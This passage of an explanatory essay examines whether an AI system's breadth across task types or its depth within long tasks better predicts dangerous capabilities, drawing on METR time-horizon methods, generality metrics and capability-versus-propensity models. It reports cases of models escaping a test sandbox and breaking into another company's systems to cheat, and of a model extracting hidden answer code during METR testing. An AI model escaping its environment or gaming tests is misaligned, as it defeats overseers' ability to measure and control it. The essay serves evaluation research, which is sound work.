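# Breadth across tasks and depth within a task as predictors of dangerous AI capabilities

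## The question and the background it needs

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system does when given a task. Developers and governments use some of these tests to judge whether a system could cause severe harm, for instance by copying itself beyond its developer's reach or by misleading the people who supervise it. A system can improve on such tests by handling more kinds of task, or by completing longer and vaguer tasks of a kind it already handled. A system's breadth is the range of task types on which it reaches a stated standard of success. A task type, or task family, is a group of tasks that call for the same skills. A system's depth is how long and open-ended a single task can be, and how much its steps can depend on earlier ones, while the system still succeeds at it.

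Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Forty of them are short, one from each of forty task types. The other sixty would each take a skilled person several days, and they all come from three of the forty types. A broad system scores 40% by passing every short task and failing every long one. A deep system can do only tasks of those three types, and it also scores 40%, by passing three short tasks and 37 long ones.

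The average does not show which system is more dangerous, because it counts successes without regard to which tasks they were, and the harm depends on which tasks a system can do. If a harmful project requires several different kinds of task (breaking into a server, opening an account, passing an identity check, paying a bill), the broad system may manage each one but lose track of the overall project, while the deep system may never get past the first task outside its three types. If the project is one long piece of software work, the deep system is the greater concern. The tie also depends on how many long tasks the test includes. With twenty instead of sixty, the same broad system would score 67% and the same deep system about 25%.

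An example protocol from 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, shows the same thing with tasks sorted by length. The protocol adds up success rates over seven levels, from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a month, and converts the sum into hours. One of its invented profiles succeeds on 70% of day-long tasks but on no week-long or month-long tasks, and scores 8.2 hours. Another succeeds on 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones, but scores only 2.8 hours because it is less reliable on short tasks. For anyone worried about month-long projects, the second profile is more concerning despite its lower score.

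### How an agent evaluation works

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the usual terms. A task has fixed inputs and fixed success criteria. Each attempt is a trial, and a grader is the logic that scores it.

In one of the guide's examples, a model has to fix a login page that lets anyone in with an empty password. Surrounding software, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The model calls a tool, the harness returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. The grader then checks that the repaired page rejects empty passwords. Grading is based on the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked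 a flight, for example, the grader checks the database for the reservation.

Results vary from one trial to the next, so evaluators repeat them. The standard summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An agent that succeeds three times in four has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. Pass@k suits harms such as a break-in that can be retried quietly until it works. If a harm requires a series of steps that must all succeed, the chance that every attempt succeeds is the closer measure. Single-try averages also mislead. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest averages 50%, as does an agent with an even chance on every task. With ten tries per task, the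 first agent still solves 50%, while the second solves 99.9%.

The score also depends on both the model and its harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Computing resources affect the score too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. That is often more than the gap between the leading models.

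Graders make mistakes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A strict pass mark can also hide progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which has 77 long tasks in 13 domains, records many runs that kept improving for hours but never passed. This is a problem for measuring depth, because a system that completes nine tenths of a week's work gets the same zero as one that stalls in the first hour.

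### What a dangerous capability evaluation adds

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm if the system, or someone using it, used it for that purpose. Many impressive skills do not qualify. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An evaluator therefore has to identify the harmful outcome, the actor who wants it, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes, what human help is still needed, and which physical obstacles remain.

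Results from biology suggest that a large gain on a written task may not carry over to the longer chain of work it belongs to. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages of the actual work. The comparison is loose because these were separate studies.

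Dangerous capability evaluations also try to measure the most a system could do, which ordinary use may not reveal. For example, a model may refuse a request that it has the skill to fulfil. Evaluators therefore use better prompts, tools and extra training to bring out hidden ability, a process called elicitation. METR proposes judging whether elicitation was sufficient by asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions testing "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the usual training to refuse.

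### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it does something of its own accord. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed evaluating the two separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both as conditions for a loss of human control, along with a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity.

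A model can be dangerously capable without any tendency to misbehave, as when an obedient model helps a criminal, and a weak model may misbehave constantly but do little harm. Capability and a bad tendency can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had found a way out of their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in took both skill and a tendency to go outside the task's bounds, which a test of skill alone would have missed.

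Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They start from item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to relate a candidate's ability to the difficulty of a question. For a capability, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit:

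$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average. A very risk-averse system takes the $10, a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, and only a system whose risk aversion is inside the band takes the middle option.

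In experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone. The propensities were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, and it is unknown whether the result extends to behavior like deceiving an overseer. *PropensityBench* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It found that models' tendency to choose unsafe actions was largely unrelated to their rank on LMArena, a public ranking of general conversational ability. LMArena doesn't measure breadth or depth, but those are also capabilities, so neither is likely to be enough to predict how often a system deceives.

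### The three dangers

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to create and maintain copies of itself without help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) splits it into two parts. The first is exfiltration, in which the system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, and the second is adaptation to its new surroundings. Shevlane and colleagues count earning money and using it to acquire computing power as part of autonomous replication.

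The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, a definition that applies whether or not a system has inner experience. The skill involves telling believable falsehoods, predicting their effect and keeping track of what to withhold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies subject to the EU's AI Act, rightly lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity.

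Long-horizon planning is the ability to make and carry out plans with many interdependent steps, and to revise them when unexpected obstacles arise. Shevlane and colleagues require that a system be able to do this within and across many domains, including unfamiliar ones.

The last definition overlaps with both predictors. Depth mostly means carrying out a long plan, so if both were measured on the same tasks, finding that depth predicts long-horizon planning would be close to a tautology. The definition also includes breadth, because it refers to many domains. A real test has to measure depth on some task types and planning on others.

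### Properties of tasks and properties of systems

Much of the confusion about breadth and depth comes from using the same word for a property of a task and a property of the system attempting it. A task has a length and a degree of openness, which is how far it leaves the goal, method or standard of success for the agent to decide. These properties are the same whichever system attempts the task. Depth is a property of the system, and means how much length, dependence and openness the system can handle before it fails. The item response formula makes the same distinction by using b for the task's difficulty and θ for the system's ability, although it measures both on the same scale.

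Chen and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often confuse. A task's horizon is the number of decisions or actions it requires in sequence. A model's context length is how much text it can attend to at once. A system's long-term memory is its ability to keep information from one step or session available later. None of these implies the others. For example, an agent that keeps summarising its notes can complete a long task with a short context, and a model with a very long context may start every session with no information from earlier ones.

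Time horizon, the usual system-side measure of depth, is the task length at which an agent succeeds a stated share of the time, usually half. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled human needs. Time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, a common misreading that METR rejects in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits that it is the amount of serial human labour a system can replace with a 50% success rate, and that systems usually finish much faster than people do. A long run is not evidence of depth if the agent fails to complete the task.

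The variety of tasks in a benchmark can likewise be mistaken for the breadth of a system. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* covers thirteen domains, but a system that meets the standard in only two of them is not broad. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate the agents themselves. They rate generality, which is close to breadth, separately from goal complexity, which is close to depth, though this does not show that the two vary separately in practice.

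### Correlation and partial correlation

A correlation, written r, measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line. It runs from −1, a perfect falling line, through 0, no linear relationship, to +1, a perfect rising line. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so breadth, depth and the score on some dangerous task may all rise together across a list of models. If they do, all three will correlate with each other, and we can learn little from those correlations alone about whether breadth or depth matters.

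Partial correlation is the correlation between two quantities after the linear effect of a third has been removed from both. In practice an analyst predicts breadth from depth with a straight line, predicts the danger score from depth with another, and correlates the errors of the two predictions. With B for breadth, D for depth and R for the danger score, this comes to

$$r_{BR\cdot D} = \frac{r_{BR} - r_{BD}\,r_{DR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{BD}^2)(1 - r_{DR}^2)}}$$

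In an invented example, breadth correlates with the danger score at 0.7, depth correlates with it at 0.8, and breadth and depth correlate with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation between breadth and the danger score, controlling for depth, is only 0.17. The partial correlation between depth and the danger score, controlling for breadth, is 0.56. Most of breadth's apparent predictive power therefore comes from its correlation with depth.

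Partial correlation becomes unreliable when breadth and depth are nearly the same measure. Suppose they correlate at 0.95, and depth correlates with the danger score at 0.80. If breadth also correlates with the danger score at 0.80, its partial correlation, controlling for depth, is 0.21. If breadth correlates with the danger score at 0.75 instead, its partial correlation is −0.05. With only a few dozen models, the difference between 0.80 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

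Noise is also a problem, because when depth is measured badly, breadth appears to predict some of what depth actually predicts. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The danger scores may be even less reliable. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties relevant to loss of control, on models up to mid-2025, and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real-world use.

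The first question is whether evaluators can measure breadth and depth separately in real systems. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions behind many test scores, is one way to find out. The second question is whether knowing both breadth and depth predicts a given danger better than knowing only one. If the two rise and fall almost together, evaluators cannot answer the second question from the scores of existing models, however many they collect.

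## Breadth: how many kinds of task a system can handle

To measure breadth, an evaluator needs a list of task types, a standard of success and a rule for combining the results. The best-known definition is precise about the standard but leaves much of the rest open. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems into levels on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They call breadth "generality" and define it as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". They use "depth" to mean how well a system does a task compared with people, whatever the task's length.

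"Levels of AGI" defines a Competent system as one that reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. An Expert system reaches the 90th percentile and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone, and an Emerging one is about as good as an unskilled person. At each level, a system is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman and narrow. The paper rates a general system by the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. In September 2023 it therefore rated ChatGPT as general but only Emerging, although ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple code.

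Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two columns are too few because generality comes in degrees. They propose six levels and assign each of four systems to one.

| Level | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
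| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

This scale usefully separates AlphaGo from a Waymo car, since driving involves many more skills than a board game. It is less useful for language models because G.3 covers everything from a system that works in a few domains to one that handles just under half of human cognitive work. ChatGPT-3.5 could only answer in text and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer, yet both are at G.3. The difference between them appears under other headings, such as goal complexity. The levels also have no numerical standard for performance, so "mastery" of one game and "successful" work across several domains could mean very different things. The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not test scores.

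### How the pass mark changes the ranking

Suppose evaluators agree on five task types and measure how often three invented systems succeed at each.

| System | Success on the five types | Types at 50% or more | Types at 80% or more | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 90%, 90%, 20%, 20% | 3 | 3 | 62% | 20% |
| B | 60% on all five | 5 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 100%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 30% | 4 | 1 | 68% | 30% |

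B is the broadest system and A the narrowest at a pass mark of 50%, but the order reverses at 80%. C has the best average but doesn't lead in any other column.

The rule that Morris and colleagues use, the minimum over most tasks, has the same problem, because the ranking in this example depends on how many tasks count as "most". If it means three types out of five, A ranks first with 90%. If it means four, C ranks first with 70%, and if it means all five, B ranks first with 60%. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, and they leave the number as an open research question.

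The right rule depends on the harm. If any one of the five skills is enough to cause it, the best score matters. If a project needs all five and the system gets one independent try at each step, its chance of finishing is the product of the five rates, which is 10% for C, 8% for B and 3% for A. The minimum, which seems a natural rule for such a project, would rank B first instead. If the system can retry unnoticed, even A will probably finish eventually. A breadth score that ignores how the skills combine can therefore rank the wrong system first.

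### What makes two tasks different types

The five types in the table were assumed, but in practice types can be chosen in several ways. Morris and colleagues suggest linguistic, mathematical, spatial, social and creative abilities, with special weight on learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), starts from a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow types based on roles, contexts, cognitive tasks or economic value. Each choice gives a different count for the same system. For example, getting a false identity past a bank's checks draws on several cognitive abilities and is not a recognised occupation, but someone assessing fraud would want to count it as a separate type.

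An ability's name is a poor guide to which tasks belong to the same type. "Spatial reasoning" sounds like one ability, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports a division into tasks on the scale of centimetres, metres and kilometres, and a warning that agents trained at one scale fail at the others. An agent trained to stitch wounds, for example, can't plan a city. This suggests a test based on behaviour, in which two tasks belong to the same type if systems that can do one can nearly always do the other. The drawback is that the number of types then depends on which systems the evaluator looks at. If next year's models can all do both stitching and city planning, the two types merge into one, and a model's measured breadth could fall without the model getting any worse.

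The behavioural test does settle how to count rewordings. A system that can solve one of a hundred rewordings of a task can usually solve the rest, so they count as one type. Testing only rewordings also gives a poor estimate of a system's average success rate over all task types. Suppose that average is 60%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across types. An evaluator who tests a hundred rewordings of one task learns the success rate for that type very well, but that rate will typically differ from the average by about 30 points. Testing one task from each of a hundred types takes the same number of trials and gives an estimate that is typically off by about 5 points.

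Even on the same questions, the grouping can change which system looks broader. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two agents and 24 questions, arranged as six tasks of four questions each. Both agents average 62.5%, but the first looks broader because it scores above zero on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. When the questions are instead grouped by subject into four domains, the first agent fails every question in one domain.

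A count of types also doesn't show which types a system can handle. Two systems that each handle ten types would have the same breadth, even if only one of them could do chemistry. Morris and colleagues point out that a system may be dangerous if it acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

### Breadth as a curve over difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid the grouping problem by ordering tasks by difficulty and not by type. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. A plot of ψ against h is the agent characteristic curve. Capability is the area under the curve:

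$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Generality measures how far the agent's successes are packed at the easy end. It is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 5 in five equal steps. One agent solves every task in the three easiest steps and none in the others, so its success rates are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Another solves 60% of the tasks at every step. Both have a capability of 3. For the agent with the sharp cut-off, M is 4.5, so the spread is √(9 − 9) = 0 and generality is infinite. For the agent with the flat curve, M is 7.5, so the spread is √(15 − 9) ≈ 2.45 and generality is about 0.41. Only the agent with the cut-off solves all the easy tasks. An agent with the unusual profile 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 also has a capability of 3, but its spread is 3.46,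 the largest possible for that capability.

People often describe generality as the steepness of this curve, as *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) does. The 2021 definition replaced slope with spread because real curves are often too jagged to have a meaningful slope. For smooth curves, slope and spread express the same idea.

The shape matters because a flat curve often means the agent fails at a whole kind of task at every level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that require finding a letter in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed their one pattern but failed simple series that followed other patterns. The measure detected this specialisation without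 anyone labelling the patterns first.

It did so only because the test contained several patterns. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares a pocket calculator that multiplies only even numbers with an ordinary one that fails on numbers too long for it. The paper reasonably counts the ordinary calculator as general for multiplication, but on a test made up entirely of multiplications, that calculator would have perfect generality while doing only one kind of task. Burden and Hernández-Orallo admit that their approach does not measure whether a system performs across very different subjects. An evaluator who wants to measure breadth with this curve still has to choose varied types of task for the test.

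The spread can also hide small gaps. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 3, except for one task type in twenty that it always fails, would have a spread of about 0.65, compared with 2.45 for the agent with the flat curve. It would therefore look very general, but that impression would be misleading if a harmful project required the missing type.

Measured generality also depends on how difficulty is defined. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked at 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they rated flowers as harder if their nearest neighbours belonged to other species, the more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When they instead used the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify each flower, the correlation was +0.11, and a different program was the most general. Difficulty ratings based on other systems'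 results can also be odd. In the Atari games that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analysed, Tennis was rated the hardest, yet weaker programs were more likely than stronger ones to succeed at it. They suggest that a program can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

Researchers often measure a task's difficulty for AI agents by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, as METR does for its time horizon. The area under the curve of success against difficulty then measures depth, and generality describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Neither measures how many types of task a system can handle, so anyone who treats this kind of "generality" as breadth may be measuring depth twice.

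### Generality in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents its ability, and that a single hidden property explains its success. They keep only the first. One piece of evidence is that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, do not reliably rank higher on LMArena, which measures conversational ability.

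Their main thought experiment has three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single set of abilities suits all three sports. The third optimises average performance over all three and succeeds. But the third engineer's list included polo from the start, while the first engineer's did not. The example therefore shows that a longer list of tasks works better than a shorter one, but not that evaluators can do without a list.

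There is a more serious problem with the definition. Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and later as the reciprocal of spread. If tasks are distributed evenly over the five steps of difficulty, the agents in the worked example tie on expected performance and differ enormously on spread, so these are not two versions of one quantity. Their formula for spread also differs from the one they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. It is

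$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. This measures how tightly the successes cluster, wherever on the scale they happen to be. The profiles 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 both have a spread of 1.5 under this formula, so an agent that fails every easy task is exactly as general as one that fails none. The argument for measuring performance across many tasks instead of a hidden trait doesn't depend on the formula, and it still seems right for dangerous capabilities, where the concern is what a system can do.

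### The objection that the tasks are known in advance

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, raises a different objection, which applies to any list of task types. Developers can make a system skilled at a known task by building their own knowledge into it or by adding training data. His example is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations and responds to a new one with the answer for the closest match. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, although it has almost no ability to handle anything unfamiliar. Adding more games to the test would not help, because developers could prepare for those too. He concludes that a test of generality needs tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

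OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, fits the description. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, using 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalisation covers a category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A hundred rewordings of the same task test local generalisation, as do new levels of a known video game.

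One reply is that the origin of a skill often makes no difference to its danger. A system trained on thousands of break-ins can break into servers even if it would learn an unrelated job poorly. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. The task is the goal for someone assessing a known route to harm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make a related distinction between actual generality (what a system can do now) and potential generality (what it could learn to do). They say their curve could measure either, but that measuring potential generality would require a map of which skills depend on which others, and they leave that to future research.

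The other reply is to keep changing the list. Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and Dhar and colleagues would draw a fresh and varied sample for each evaluation. Giving this reply means accepting most of the objection. It also works only if testers can invent tasks that are really different from anything in a model's training data, which is hard to establish when the model was trained on a large part of the internet.

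The objection is strongest where a harmful project would force the system to improvise. A high score on familiar types of task may then overstate the system's breadth, because it will face types its developers didn't prepare it for. Chollet adds that generality is always relative to some range of tasks. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when the aim is to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. An evaluator should therefore say which range of tasks a breadth score refers to.

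### Whether generality makes a system more dangerous

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect specialised agents to cause trouble mainly within their own domain, and general ones to carry risks from one sector to another. Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that capability, generality and control affect risk in different ways and that evaluators should measure them separately. They use "control" to mean how reliable and deliberate an agent's actions are. They define it formally as the maximum possible entropy, or unpredictability, of the states the agent visits minus their actual entropy.

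On their account, it is harder to foresee how a more capable system will do a task, because nobody can fully predict an agent that is better at the task than they are. Very incapable systems are dangerous too, since they fail at their duties, but those failures are foreseeable. A more general system has to be shown to be safe on more kinds of task, but generality can also reduce risk. If two systems have the same capability, the more general one is worse at the hardest tasks, which may be the most dangerous. It is also more predictable, because anyone who knows how difficult a task is can tell whether the system will succeed.

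In the worked example, someone who knows a task's difficulty can predict every result of the agent with the profile 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, but the best guess is right only 60% of the time for the agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every step. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they reanalysed results from ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells. Most of the rats had low generality, and the number of smells a rat had to remember was a poor guide to whether it would succeed. But this kind of prediction needs a reliable scale of difficulty, and it covers capability, not propensity.

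A simple calculation also supports the claim about equal capability. On a project with four steps of difficulty 2 and only one try at each, the agent with the sharp cut-off always succeeds, while the agent with the flat curve succeeds 13% of the time. If the project also has a fifth step of difficulty 5, the agent with the sharp cut-off never succeeds, while the other succeeds about 8% of the time. Generality therefore raises the risk from projects made up of easy steps but lowers it for projects that include a hard one.

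There is reasonable evidence that capability and generality can vary separately in practice, although Burden and Hernández-Orallo say that the three factors influence one another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report the correlation between capability and generality for thirteen combinations of test, participants and difficulty scale. It ranges from −0.32 to 0.92, and nine of the thirteen values are between −0.2 and 0.2. The participants were people, animals, game-playing programs and image classifiers, but not language models working as agents.

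The argument about control is the weakest of the three. Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal in a limited number of steps without falling into a pit, which it cannot leave. Risk is the chance of falling in. They argue that more control lowers this risk because an agent that moves less randomly is less likely to stray from the successful path. They did not report running any agents on the grid, and the conclusion does not follow from their definitions. They average control only over grids where the agent is very likely to reach the goal and therefore unlikely to fall into a pit. Most of the risk comes from the grids that this average excludes.

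Two agents might both walk straight to the goal on the same half of the grids, while on the other half one wanders harmlessly until time runs out and the other walks into a pit every time. They would have the same capability, generality and control, but the first would never fall into a pit and the second would do so half the time. They differ only in what they do when they fail, which an evaluator would have to record separately.

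## Depth: how long, dependent and open a task can be

A system's depth here means how long, dependent and open a task it can complete. A task is more dependent when each step relies more on the results of earlier ones, and more open when the agent has to define more of the task for itself. Morris and colleagues use "depth" to mean level of skill, which this definition leaves out. A program that transcribes a minute of speech better than any professional is highly skilled but has almost no depth.

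Length, dependence and openness can vary separately. Copying ten thousand addresses from paper into a database is long, but no entry depends on another. Finding a fault in an unfamiliar server may take only twenty minutes, but the result of each check determines what to check next. Writing a few lines for a friend's wedding takes little time and few steps, but the writer has to decide what would make the lines good.

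### Length: how METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of length is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The Time Horizon 1.1 version has 228 tasks.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

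Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the agent's chance of success. A higher α means a more able agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula for capability with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

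$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent has an α of 4.2 and a β of 0.6, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same equation gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes and a 99% horizon of 38 seconds. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to what this agent can do dependably. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

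A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts work as one task only if it forms a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The time horizon thus reflects some sequential dependence, although METR doesn't measure how much each task has.

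### Where time horizons become unreliable

Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Lower estimates can also be very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she does not take the number literally.

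The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the collection. When METR expanded it from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR moved to new testing software at the same time, but attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

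Human times are another source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time, which measures the rate of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

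A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models in the data, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

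Estimates of a model's time horizon also depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

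It is hard to say which figure an evaluator should prefer. Counting a run in which the model cheats as a failure understates its ability if the model could also have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits a different skill, finding holes in a test environment, which could itself be dangerous. Either way, the model's propensity to cheat affects a figure that is supposed to measure capability.

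METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months.

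### Sequential dependence: work and depth measured separately

People often write a program in small pieces and test each one. AI agents can often write the whole program at once, which METR gives as one reason they finish faster. A task that takes a person eight hours may therefore involve very little back-and-forth for an agent. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this back-and-forth directly. The study used terminal tasks, where in each turn an agent sends a batch of typed commands to a computer and reads the output.

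They describe a task by two quantities from parallel computing. Work is the number of operations the task requires once everything about its environment is known. Sequential depth, which they simply call depth, is the number of turns that must happen one after another because each depends on reading the result of the last. In symbols:

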